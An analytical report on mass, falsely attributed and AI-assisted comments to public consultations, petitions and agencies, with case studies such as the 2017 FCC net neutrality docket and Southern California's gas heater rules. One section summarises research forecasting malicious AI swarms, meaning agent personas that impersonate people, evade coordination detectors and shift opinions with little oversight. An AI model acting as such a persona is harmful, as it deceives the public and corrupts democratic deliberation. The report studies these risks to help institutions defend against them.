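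Minorities with strong preferences lose the most from this. In Hill's model, candidates sometimes side with a minority even when they know the majority disagrees, because the minority has shown that it cares more by taking action that requires effort. When the minority cares enough, its gain outweighs the majority's loss, so voters as a whole benefit. If letters take no effort, a majority with weak preferences can appear to care just as much as the minority.

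Even before AI agents, however, counts were an imperfect measure. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) treats protest as a signal to a political leader. In the model, some extremists take part whatever they privately know, in order to manipulate the decision, while moderates who are nearly indifferent stay at home. Only the activist moderates convey information. A sensible leader therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists and changes policy if the remainder passes a threshold. Agents make that subtraction much harder, because there is no obvious upper limit on how many letters a few determined people could now produce.

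The example also assumed that a letter costs everyone the same. Suppose that 100 of the library's 300 keenest defenders work nights or write the language badly, so that a letter costs them £60 instead of £20. The council then receives 200 letters and underestimates the strength of feeling. An AI tool that cut their cost to £20 would make the count more accurate. In an interview introduced by Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill says that AI can make signals in hiring more or less informative, depending above all on whether it helps the strongest candidates most. In his experiments, according to Columbia Business School, AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%.

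Larger losses have occurred where people wrote for strangers. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan describes Cui, Dias and Ye's study of five million cover letters on a freelancing site. AI use raised an applicant's chance of a callback, but the correlation between tailoring a letter to the job and getting a callback fell by 51%, and employers turned to applicants' work history instead. A council has no such record to consult when a stranger writes to it about a library.

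Petitions give a closer comparison. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a site that added an AI writing tool. Between samples from before and after the change, the share of petitions that a detector classed as AI-written rose from 9.4% to 53.3%, and readers' average rating of the writing rose from 2.73 to 3.43. The petitions did not succeed more often. The signalling model predicts this result when everyone's writing improves at once, but it would also occur if writing quality had never mattered much.

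The signalling model also assumes that readers notice when a signal starts to take little effort to send. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) casts doubt on this assumption. It found that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI use is widespread. An official who has not adjusted would assume that a thousand people had each given up an evening to write, even if their letters took almost no effort.

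Some costly messages to politicians contain no argument. Rasmusen (1993) suggested that people send them hoping that the politician will investigate the issue and change position. If anyone can send such a message for a pound, the politician will either investigate every issue or learn to ignore the messages.

### One operator, many names

If one operator can pose as many people, any scheme that counts participants measures the operator's resources rather than the number of people. The proof comes from computer security. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that, without a trusted central authority, machines that know one another only through messages cannot ensure that each is admitted only once, except under conditions that no large system meets.

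His reasoning applies quite directly to venues. Two strangers can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment. But an attacker with a thousand times the resources of the weakest honest participant can solve a thousand puzzles at once and pass as a thousand participants. Making the puzzles harder doesn't help, because it locks out the weakest honest participants first. If the tests are not simultaneous, the attacker can pass them one after another and create any number of identities. Vouching fails as well, because if a forum accepts anyone whom three members recommend, an attacker with three accounts can add as many more as he likes.

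If a convincing false signature on a petition costs a penny, 100,000 of them cost £1,000, and the total shows only that someone was willing to spend that much. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* treats trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the problem, but notes that someone has to ensure each person gets exactly one certificate, in practice through a manual or in-person process, and has to find and cancel lost and stolen ones. Douceur's result therefore supports a limit per verified person. It gives no reason to ask whether that person used an agent, since a thousand hired humans with several accounts each would make the count unreliable in the same way.

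A venue that weighs reasons gives no credit for copies, so it is immune to this attack, but it can still fail if there is too much to read. Suppose a consultation attracts 200 letters from residents, ten of which each make a point found in no other letter. At three minutes a letter, an official with 100 hours to spare reads them all in ten hours and finds all ten points. Then 5,000 agent letters arrive that repeat familiar arguments in fresh words. Reading all 5,200 letters would take 260 hours. In 100 hours she can read 2,000, and if she takes them in random order, she can expect to find about four of the ten points.

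This result depends on her being unable to tell the agents' letters from the residents'. Otherwise, she would read the residents' letters first and lose nothing. If the agents' letters contain new points, she may even gain.

She could also have a model sort the letters, which would solve the shortage of time but bring back correlated error. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. An AI sorter would tend to approve the errors it shares with the agents that wrote the letters, and it might misfile a letter from a resident who had spotted one of those errors.

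### Paying to move a price

A trader gains nothing by splitting a stake among many accounts in a prediction market, but anyone with money can still push the price. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed a market in which a formula determines how much that costs. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) replaces the trader on the other side with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. A patron who wants the forecast funds the program. It raises the price of "yes" contracts as people buy them, and the price moves more slowly when the liquidity parameter, b, is larger.

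If traders have bought x more "yes" contracts than "no" contracts, the price of "yes" is e^(x/b)/(e^(x/b) + 1). Suppose b is 100, x starts at 0, so the price starts at $0.50, and a manipulator wants to raise the price to $0.60.

1. The price reaches 0.60 when e^(x/100) equals 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. He therefore has to buy 100 × ln 1.5, or 40.55, contracts.
2. The program charges him 100 × ln((1.5 + 1)/2), which is $22.31, or about 55 cents a contract.
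3. If the true chance of the event is 50%, his contracts are worth $20.27 on average.
4. He loses $2.04 on average.

A manipulator loses about two dollars on average by making an even chance look like 60%. Pushing the price to $0.90 would cost $161, with an average loss of $51. All these figures grow in proportion to b, so with b at 10,000, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.60 would cost $2,231 and lose $204 on average. The patron's maximum loss grows too. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) states that under Hanson's rule, the market maker can lose at most b × ln 2 on a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds, or $69 when b is 100. The same limit applies to *LOPMM* and similar designs. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that b should reflect how important the question is. Minor questions would then get thin markets, which are the cheapest to distort.

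A trader who knows that the true chance is 50% can sell until the price falls from $0.60 back to $0.50, and her average profit equals the manipulator's loss, $2.04. Few people would spend ten minutes checking a council's planning timetable for that amount, but it would be worthwhile for an agent that can check it for a few cents. The manipulator would lose money again each time he pushed the price back up. In thin markets, cheap agents ought to make manipulation harder to sustain, provided that some of them have the right information.

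Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, explain why somebody has to profit from such checking. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn anything by gathering it, so nobody would pay to do so, and prices could not reflect it. In their model, prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, and the traders' advantage just covers the cost of their research.

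Two of their results favour agents. When information becomes cheaper, prices become more informative. When there is more noise, meaning price movement unrelated to information, more traders find it worth becoming informed, until the price is as informative as before. A clumsy manipulator adds this kind of noise, which attracts informed traders who correct the price.

The favourable results depend on the quality of the information. In the model, every informed trader observes the same signal about what an asset will pay, and everybody knows how reliable that signal is. Thousands of agents running on one model may well share a signal, but nobody can be sure how good it is. If the signal were wrong, the price would reflect the error, and traders who trusted the price would be worse informed than if they had ignored it. Correlated errors would therefore mislead a market as they mislead a vote.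 Grossman and Stiglitz also conjecture that there is very little trading when nearly everyone is informed, since traders with the same beliefs have little reason to trade.

### Coordinated swarms as a forecast

These models take the human participants' opinions as given. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that agents will also change those opinions. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone, adapt to people's responses, work with little human oversight and can operate across platforms.

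Schroeder and colleagues expect such swarms to outdo earlier propaganda mostly because they would need less human labour. One operator could run thousands of personas, which could map a community, learn its slang, try out many versions of a message and stay for years. Detectors that look for accounts posting the same thing at the same time would miss them. Schroeder and colleagues contrast this with Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, which human staff ran. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper attributes this partly to the limits of human operators. Automation would remove those limits, but it would not by itself make strangers persuasive. As evidence that swarms could persuade people, the paper cites laboratory experiments in which models shifted firmly held beliefs.

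The predicted harm to venues comes from people's judgements becoming less independent. People adjust their opinions to what they think their peers believe, so a large number of seemingly unconnected voices can lead many of them to the same mistake. By the formula for correlated judgements, 1,000 residents whose errors correlate at 0.02 provide about as much information as 48 independent judgements. If a swarm of agents raises the correlation to 0.1, they provide about as much as ten. A consultation could lose four fifths of its information this way without receiving any submissions from agents, and no rule about who may submit would prevent that.

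Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms mainly where platforms reward engagement and do little to check who is speaking. They name trends that could reduce the harms, including growing scepticism and a move to smaller communities and accountable news outlets. They doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because outrage spreads more easily than nuance and honest operators will not impersonate people.

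In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are already running influence operations at scale. They expect to see mixed operations first, in which people supply the accounts, local knowledge and strategy, while AI translates posts and produces them in volume and variety. A ban on autonomous agents would miss much of such a campaign, since a person could approve every post.

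## Case reports of consultations flooded with automated comments

For years, agencies that run consultations have dealt with campaigns in which people use software to produce comments in bulk. The largest on record dates from 2017, well before chatbots could write a passable letter.

Reports of such campaigns often call the comments "fake" or "AI-generated" without separating volume, false attribution and AI authorship, any of which can occur alone. If a campaign group persuades a million people to send the same letter, the agency receives a large volume of correctly attributed comments. A firm that signs one letter with a stranger's name commits false attribution, even if a human wrote every word. The library resident's letter involves only AI authorship. The US Administrative Conference treated the three separately in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*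 (2021) because each causes agencies a different problem. For example, it advised agencies to use software that groups duplicates, which saves reading time but can't show whether the person named on a letter agreed to send it.

### The net neutrality docket, 2017

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments, a record. *New York Attorney General* (Tali Arbel, Associated Press, 2021) reported that an investigation by the state's attorney general, Letitia James, had found nearly 18 million of them to be fake.

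| Sender | Fake comments | Position on repeal | Names on the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband for America, an industry group | over 8.5 million | for | real people who had not agreed |
| A 19-year-old student in California | over 7.7 million | against | invented |
| Unidentified | over 1.6 million | against | many with addresses outside the US |

The industry group spent $4.2 million, or about 49 cents a comment. Most of the effort went into getting names, for which the campaign relied on lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details. According to Law&Crime, nearly 80% of the comments were supposed to come from people who had given their details in return for a reward, such as a discounted children's film or a free trial of a male enhancement product. An invitation to oppose net neutrality ran beside the offers. The lead generators had promised to obtain each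 person's consent, but James concluded that they fabricated it.

According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, an industry group hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm in California. The firm reported that its adverts had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to send comments to the FCC, but it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a data breach and most of the others from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding. Another comment in the docket carried the name of a man in Nassau County, New York, who had been dead for seven years.

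Writing the comments took little effort. The Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014* classified 90% of the comments as form letters. In an earlier round of the same dispute, about 700,000 comments on one side had used identical wording. By 2017, some senders were using templates with interchangeable phrases. A letter with ten gaps and five possible phrases for each gap has 5^10 versions, or nearly ten million, and a beginner could write the program that fills in the gaps.

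Shared templates also helped to expose the campaign. Shortly before the FCC's vote, the data scientist Jeff Kao compared the wording of all 22 million comments and concluded that more than a million of those supporting repeal were probably fake (Fortune, 2017). He found more than 17 million duplicates or near-duplicates, but recognised that many came from legitimate campaigns that give real supporters a text to send. His figure for the fakes was far below the 8.5 million that James later attributed to the industry. Wording can reveal a template but not whether the people named had agreed, so her investigators had to check the firms' records of consent. They found that the California firm had fabricated nearly all of its records in at least three other campaigns as well.

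The FCC repealed its net neutrality rules. Decker's *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal* reported that the commission's final order denied relying on the suspicious comments and rejected calls for a delay. The denial is plausible, since the commission had proposed the repeal itself and more of the fake comments opposed it (9.3 million) than supported it. The industry seems to have wanted the numbers to help the chairman, Ajit Pai, make his case. One executive, himself a former FCC chairman, wrote in an email that they would let Pai "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". So even if an agency weighs only the reasons given in comments, a false count can help it defend its decision to the public.

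In May 2021, more than three years after the vote, James announced that three lead generators had agreed to pay $4.4 million and change how they ran campaigns. James found no evidence that the broadband companies had known of the fraud, so she did not conclude that they had broken New York law.

A ban on AI would not have stopped any of this, because the student used ordinary automation software and the lead generators used copied lists. Language models reduce the cost of writing comments, but that cost was already close to nothing. The expensive part was real people's names, and a model does not make it easier to get their consent. The campaign's fake comments could be challenged under ordinary fraud law, but only after the decision they were meant to support.

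### Gas heaters in Southern California, 2025

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules, 1111 and 1121, that would have encouraged households to replace gas heaters with electric ones. Manufacturers would have had to raise the electric share of their sales from 30% in 2027 to 90% in 2036 and pay a fee on each gas appliance. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

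Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though its agenda items usually draw no more than five comments. In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, in an investigation that Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick, a Washington company, sells software that campaigns use to contact likely supporters and send their messages to officials. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, explained the total by saying the company had approached more than half a million people from its database. If so, about one in 25 agreed to send a message.

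Klink had taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored article for a trade magazine in August 2025. The district's staff also had suspicions. *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, by Alison Takemura, describes an email that thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several messages signed by different people had come from one CiviClick address. The shared address is weak evidence by itself, since a platform that sends messages for its users may well use a single address.

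The staff then asked some of the people whose names were on the emails whether they had sent them. Accounts differ on how many people they contacted. The Los Angeles Times referred only to a small subset, the district's spokeswoman told Takemura that it was 172, and Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* gives "roughly 175". All three report that five people replied, of whom two confirmed sending a message and three knew nothing about it.

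Advocates for the rules cite the three denials as a sign of widespread fraud, but the evidence is too weak to show that. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false comments would run from about 15% to 95%, or from 3,000 to 19,000 of the emails. They were not a random sample, because 167 others didn't reply. Some of those may have thought the district's question was spam. Others may never have received it, since an impersonator can attach a real name to an invented email address. The district was right to call the result inconclusive, though the check does prove that some of the comments were false and some were genuine.

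Evidence of AI authorship is weaker still. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, though the headline on the reprint suggests otherwise. CiviClick advertises AI that drafts individual letters, but Clevinger denied that the company had used it in this campaign. Dylan Plummer, who campaigns for the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, said he was highly sceptical of the denial. Nobody has published an analysis of the emails that would settle whether AI wrote them.

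South Coast AQMD lists the comment letters it received on its page for the two rules, many of them in batches. The batches contain about 860 letters against the rules and 24 in favour, and cities, companies and individuals sent other letters separately. The total is far below 20,000, probably because the campaign addressed its emails to board members. Some of the 860 may also have come through the platform, but if most did not, there was substantial opposition without it.

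The board voted the rules down by 7 to 5, so two members changing sides would have reversed the result. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink claimed in his article that the platform had made the decisive difference, but a consultant has a reason to say that his campaign worked, and the losing side has a reason to blame fraud. The board was also under other pressure. Almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and the local US attorney had threatened to sue. V. Manuel Perez, a member who voted no, cited the cost to homeowners and small businesses in a statement his office published three days later. He would be unlikely to mention the emails even if they had influenced him, so his statement does not settle the matter either.

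The board sent the rules back to a committee. In early 2026, advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote in March. The district was considering a secure portal for comments, possibly with a check that each sender is human. State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill that would let agencies disregard comments from AI systems.

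If Clevinger is telling the truth, a ban on AI would not have affected any of the emails. If he isn't, the district would have had to prove that a model wrote them, which it could not do even after examining their language and metadata. A ban would also have targeted the wrong problem, because the three people who denied writing to the district objected to the use of their names, and they would have had the same objection to a human forger. Messaging each sender to ask for confirmation would have caught some of the forgeries, at least where the contact details were real.

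### The Bay Area and North Carolina

Similar complaints followed around San Francisco, where the Bay Area Air District was considering several standards to reduce toxic air pollution in nine counties. According to the Sierra Club (2026), an industry association, the Common Sense Coalition, used the Speak4 platform to email the district's board members. The Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66, backs the coalition.

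Journalists exposed this case by contacting the supposed senders. According to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026), the San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who had not consented to the emails sent in their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said his letter was forged. These denials are enough to establish that some emails were falsely attributed, but not how many. The Sierra Club called the operation "AI-powered", and Speak4 promotes its software the same way, but that doesn't prove that AI wrote these particular emails.

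The district was still considering the standards in March 2026, so the emails could not yet have changed a decision. The Sierra Club asked three district attorneys to investigate, and state lawmakers wrote to the attorney general. As in Southern California, a rule against AI would not have addressed the main wrong, because the victims objected to letters they had never seen.

In North Carolina, CiviClick sent county commissioners emails in support of a gas pipeline. Two of the commissioners wrote back and found that their constituents had no idea what they were talking about. Takemura credits E&E News with reporting this in 2025.

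The commissioners found out because their replies reached the real constituents. In a future campaign, the operator could control the return addresses and have AI agents answer as the supposed constituents. Nobody could have kept up eight million such correspondences in 2017. A ban would not physically prevent this, so an email reply, which is good evidence of a person now, may soon be poor evidence. An agency would then need contact details from a source other than the comment itself, such as the electoral roll.

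### Washington State's tax hearings, 2026

Early in 2026, Washington State's legislature debated a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million, to begin in 2028. People there can testify on a bill or sign in online as "pro" or "con", and the legislature publishes the number of sign-ins on each side.

More than 90,000 people appeared to have signed in against Washington's income tax bill, and Republican lawmakers cited the figure as proof that the tax was unpopular. According to The Spokesman-Review, the sign-in form asks for a name, address and contact details but does not seem to check them. The Washington Senate Republican Caucus' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* disputes this and refers to safeguards against bots.

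The false entries came to light because whoever made them chose conspicuous names. Senator Victoria Hunt, one of the bill's sponsors, was listed as an opponent. So was Adam Glickman, an official of a union that strongly supported the tax, whose name somebody had entered at 4:32 a.m. The Stranger's *Uh Oh, Someone Might Be Doing Fraud* reported that at least 100 people had complained of impersonation to Invest in Washington Now, a group that campaigned for the tax.

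Invest in Washington Now also found 37,824 repeated names in the sign-ins, 15,573 in the Senate's and 22,251 in the House's. It acknowledged that some would be different people with common names, but said certain names appeared 50 or 100 times. April Berg, chair of the House Finance Committee, said at the committee's hearing that an initial review had found over 19,000 duplicates, the Everett Post reported.

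Even if all 37,824 duplicates were false and all of them were among the 90,000 "con" sign-ins, more than 52,000 would remain. That is still a lot of opposition, although the remainder could include impersonated people whose names appear only once. Opponents of the tax responded to the talk of bots by posting that they were human and had signed in "con". Invest in Washington Now pointed to polls in which more than 60% of respondents supported the tax. Heavy opposition in the sign-ins is compatible with majority support in the polls, because people choose whether to sign in, while pollsters choose whom to ask.

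It is unclear who was responsible. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), a blogger's analysis, disputes the inference that the anti-tax side cheated, and notes that the allegation depends on a pro-tax group's study of the "con" entries. Opponents might have padded their total, but a prankster might have added the sponsor's name for fun, or someone might have added it to discredit the total. The list alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

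The sign-ins did not stop the bill in the Senate, where all but three Democrats voted for it within days of the public hearing. Members of both parties in the House expressed concern about the system.

*Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) described the campaign as apparently the first to use an AI-backed system. Any AI involved had little to do, because a sign-in needs only a name, an address and a choice between two words, which a short script could fill in from a list of names. The same name was entered a hundred times, which suggests a crude program. A ban on AI would not have kept such a program out. Allowing one sign-in per verified person would have prevented the duplicates and most of the impersonation, but it would also have put off some legitimate participants, who at present need only fill in a short form.

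### Petitions and prolific individuals

The best-known petition fraud in Britain also came before language models. In 2016 more than four million people appeared to sign a petition on Parliament's website for a second referendum on leaving the European Union. The House of Commons Petitions Committee removed about 77,000 signatures as fraudulent. The website listed some 39,000 signatures as coming from Vatican City, which has fewer than a thousand inhabitants. Posts on the message board 4chan suggested that people had used automated scripts.

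The fraudulent signatures made up less than 2% of the total, and the petition had many times the 100,000 signatures needed for Parliament to consider a debate. Parliament debated it and the government refused a second referendum, as would have happened without the fraud. But 77,000 false signatures would give an unpopular petition more than three-quarters of the signatures it needed, and a more careful operator would have used British postcodes. Checking who is signing is the useful protection here, since a signature contains no text for an AI to write.

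According to Law&Crime, the three lead generators in the net neutrality settlements had worked on more than 100 other campaigns and helped produce over 3.5 million signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and officials. The attorney general's findings about the FCC comments make these signatures hard to trust, though they don't prove that all of them were false.

A few people can also flood a consultation without hiding who they are. In Japan, 46 people accounted for 3,940 submissions to the government's consultation on its energy plan, an average of about 86 each. Officials can avoid mistaking these for the views of 3,940 people by grouping submissions by sender. A ban on AI would not have prevented anyone from pasting text 86 times. A cap of one submission per person would have reduced the 3,940 to 46, but at the risk of losing useful points from later submissions. Grouping is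 therefore better than a cap for consultations, provided that the names are real.

A British service comes closest to the kind of agent that a ban would be meant to exclude. Planning Magazine describes a tool that uses AI to register a citizen's objection to housing projects and automatically sends it to every project under review. The citizen is real and does object to new housing, but once the system comments on projects she has never looked at, her participation is autonomous rather than AI-assisted. A ban would stop this service if it complied, but would miss everyone who signed other people's names in the cases above. A planning officer might reasonably want to restrict the service, because an objection sent to every project contains almost no information about any one of them. But the officer can already give such an objection little weight, for the same reason that an agency may disregard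 a comment that raises no relevant point.

### How the cases came to light

Almost all of these campaigns were discovered because someone made a mistake. Operators submitted comments under the name of a dead man, the sponsor of the bill or the Vatican. A consultant boasted in a trade magazine, and a platform thanked an official for opposing his own rule. An operator could avoid these mistakes by using invented but ordinary names, varying the wording and keeping quiet, and AI would help with varying the wording. The known cases are therefore probably cruder than the undiscovered ones, and nobody can tell from them how many of those there are.

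They are probably larger, too. South Coast's agenda items normally receive a handful of comments, so 20,000 emails are bound to make people suspicious. Thirty letters would also be several times the usual number, but they would look like a neighbourhood taking an interest, and an official might read them all and be moved by them. A campaign of that size would cost almost nothing, and newspapers would be unlikely to cover it, so case reports would miss it even if it were common.

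The findings also depend on who investigated. James's office examined both sides of the net neutrality docket and found millions of fake comments on each. In California and Washington, the accusations came mainly from the side that the comments had hurt, and in Washington that side had examined its opponents' entries. A review of the "pro" sign-ins might also have found duplicates. These reports therefore cannot establish which side cheats more. They can also overstate the number of fake comments as easily as they understate it. Two of the five people who answered South Coast had written their letters, so a tally that treated all 20,000 emails as fake would be wrong about those two.

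## Counts of AI-assisted submissions across agencies and countries

Several research groups have tried to find out how common AI-assisted submissions are by searching across whole governments or large collections of comments. None measured how many submissions had no real person behind them, which is what a venue would most want to know.

### Surges that somebody blamed on AI

Schmitz and colleagues made the widest search, covering 12 countries and 13 areas of government in each, from tax to public consultations. A language model with web search named 2,288 services that AI might be flooding. Further model runs gathered evidence and recommended which to keep, and one of the researchers made the final decisions. They kept 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions, each of which had to meet three criteria:

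1. There is a specific, plausible way in which AI could make the service easier to use. For example, a chatbot might draft a complaint that people can file online.
2. Official statements or another good source show a change in demand that this could have caused. A rising line in the volume figures is not enough.
3. The government, or a reputable outside source such as an established newspaper, has blamed the change on AI.

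The third criterion eliminated the most candidates. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

In 87% of the cases, AI helped people produce legally sophisticated text with little effort, and people almost always did the rest by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of agents working through government websites on their own. On this evidence, the surges consist almost entirely of AI-assisted participation. However, autonomous submissions could be missing from the dataset because nobody noticed them. An official can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter, but an agent that ticks boxes on a form leaves the same record as a person.

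The design doesn't support any claim about cause. The search collected only positive cases, so it can't show how common they are, and only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly volume figures. Some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have independently made the same mistake. But officials read the same news about AI and may attribute their growing workloads to it.

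A rising number of submissions can be a misleading measure of AI use, as complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, show. According to the CFPB (2026), complaints rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and reached 1.66 million in 2023. Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026) gives about 3.2 million for 2024 and 6.6 million for 2025. AI probably contributed to the growth. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated that roughly 18% of the text in these complaints was AI-assisted by late 2024. Even if 18% of all complaints in 2024 were AI-assisted and nobody would have sent them without AI, AI would explain at most 580,000 of that year's increase of about 1.5 million.

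The federal courts provide better evidence of an effect. People without a lawyer brought about 11% of US civil cases for two decades. Their share rose to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, and one in five complaints now contains AI-generated text, according to Developments Today's *Federal courts are seeing a new kind of AI pressure*, which describes a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California. A rise after two decades of stability is harder to explain without AI, though other causes are possible.

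People can win money by suing but seldom gain any by commenting on a proposed rule. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in services that pay well and used to be difficult to apply for, such as courts and tax administration. Only 27% of their cases concerned channels such as consultations and requests for government records. Companies can still gain or lose a lot of money from a consultation, as the gas heater vote in Southern California showed, so the low reward for individuals protects consultations only from ordinary users.

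### What the surges did to the agencies

Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate. They found overworked staff, requests for larger budgets and calls to relax the duty to reply, but nothing as bad as some earlier mass comment campaigns. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* made the findings sound more urgent, reporting a warning that public authorities would soon run out of capacity unless they acted quickly. Schmitz and colleagues consider an operational collapse unlikely. They expect governments to cope, but worry about how they will do it.

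A government can suppress demand by adding friction, such as fees, caps and in-person appointments, or by reducing what a successful applicant gains. It can also increase its capacity to meet demand by redesigning the service or using AI to process submissions. Governments had responded in just over half of the 84 cases, mostly in small ways. They added friction in 14, made minor changes to the service in 13 and introduced AI tools in 21. Australia, for instance, considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japan blocked some submissions to its energy consultation by IP address.

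Friction works quickly, but it deters poorer people and those less comfortable online the most. A £20 fee might stop a tenant from submitting the first objection she has written with a chatbot's help, while a company running a campaign would hardly notice it. Friction also doesn't shorten long filings, such as the 4,000-page ones some German social courts have received. Redesigning a service avoids these problems but can take years, so a government that waits until submissions surge may have only friction available. Schmitz and colleagues therefore advise governments to build digital identity checks into the most exposed services beforehand, so that agencies can enforce a cap per person.

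GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) more closely. The agency received 44,821 comments on a 2023 proposal about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, and some commenters disclosed that AI had helped them. Another proposal that year, on a tax credit for clean hydrogen, drew 29,989 comments, many from templates that interest groups had given their members. IRS officials told GAO that AI words each person's comment differently even when everyone is making the same point, which makes duplicates harder to group. The IRS's grouping software helped with the digital asset comments, but officials have used it on only about five regulations.

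In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Febrizio (2023) had a chatbot write a passable comment and predicted that such tools were unlikely to bring new problems to notice and comment. The prediction has held up fairly well on workload. Officials said that neither surge substantially changed their timetable, but that they had enough staff at the time. The prediction has held up less well on duplicates, because a form letter that AI rewords for every sender is a new difficulty for the people sorting the comments.

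GAO doesn't estimate how many of the comments AI wrote, and the IRS has no means of telling. GAO recommended that the IRS adopt procedures for identifying, documenting and handling mass comments, including AI-assisted ones. The Treasury, which oversees the IRS, disagreed, arguing that its existing guidelines reflect long experience and deliberately allow for judgement. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on the subject. The IRS could not fully carry out the recommendation without a way to identify AI-written text, but it could group comments by the point they make. IRS officials also say they must consider any unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it, which leaves little room to exclude comments.

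### Running comments through a detector

Some researchers have tried to measure AI use directly with software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes a test on 144 comments from two 2025 proceedings, one on replacing old telephone networks and one on satellite licensing. The detector, Pangram, classified 131 comments as fully human and two as fully AI-generated, and found traces of AI in the other 11.

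For example, in a filing from the satellite company Embratel, the opening sections on the company's background and foreign ownership scored below 4% on the detector's scale. Several later sections on routine matters, such as coordination between operators and data reporting, scored above 50%. The institute thinks lawyers wrote the parts that needed their expertise and used AI for the rest, which seems plausible.

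The sample is small, and the institute acknowledges that these proceedings attracted mainly companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. These commenters have lawyers and sign their own names. Mass campaigns target other kinds of proceeding, so the test provides little evidence about those campaigns.

A different docket gave a very different result. Lambert (2026), in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes*, ran 707 comments on US student aid through another detector, which flagged 215 (30%) as probably AI-written. Lambert is the marketing director of Originality.ai, which sells the detector, and so has an interest in a high figure. The test left out 417 comments of fewer than 100 words. If none of those were AI-written, the share for the whole docket would be 19%.

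Lambert adds that 84% of the flagged comments mentioned eligibility, and infers that AI text concentrates on the topics that matter most to policy. This doesn't follow without knowing what share of the unflagged comments mentioned it. On a docket about who should get student aid, most people probably mentioned eligibility too.

The gap between 1% and 30% could come from the commenters or from the detectors, because each test used a different detector on a different set of comments. Running both detectors on both sets would help separate the two explanations. Even a perfect detector could not show whether 215 comments came from 215 students who each had a chatbot tidy up a genuine complaint or from one operator using 215 invented names.

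### Totals that mislead without any AI

Counting comments doesn't require detecting AI, but the totals have other problems. Marcum and Paine (2026) analysed 19.77 million comments published on Regulations.gov in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* The yearly average was about 46,000 from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. The growth didn't come from agencies opening more dockets. The first jump came long before chatbots could write a comment, and ChatGPT appeared only towards the end of the last period. The earliest figures are the least reliable because agencies moved their records to the site gradually.

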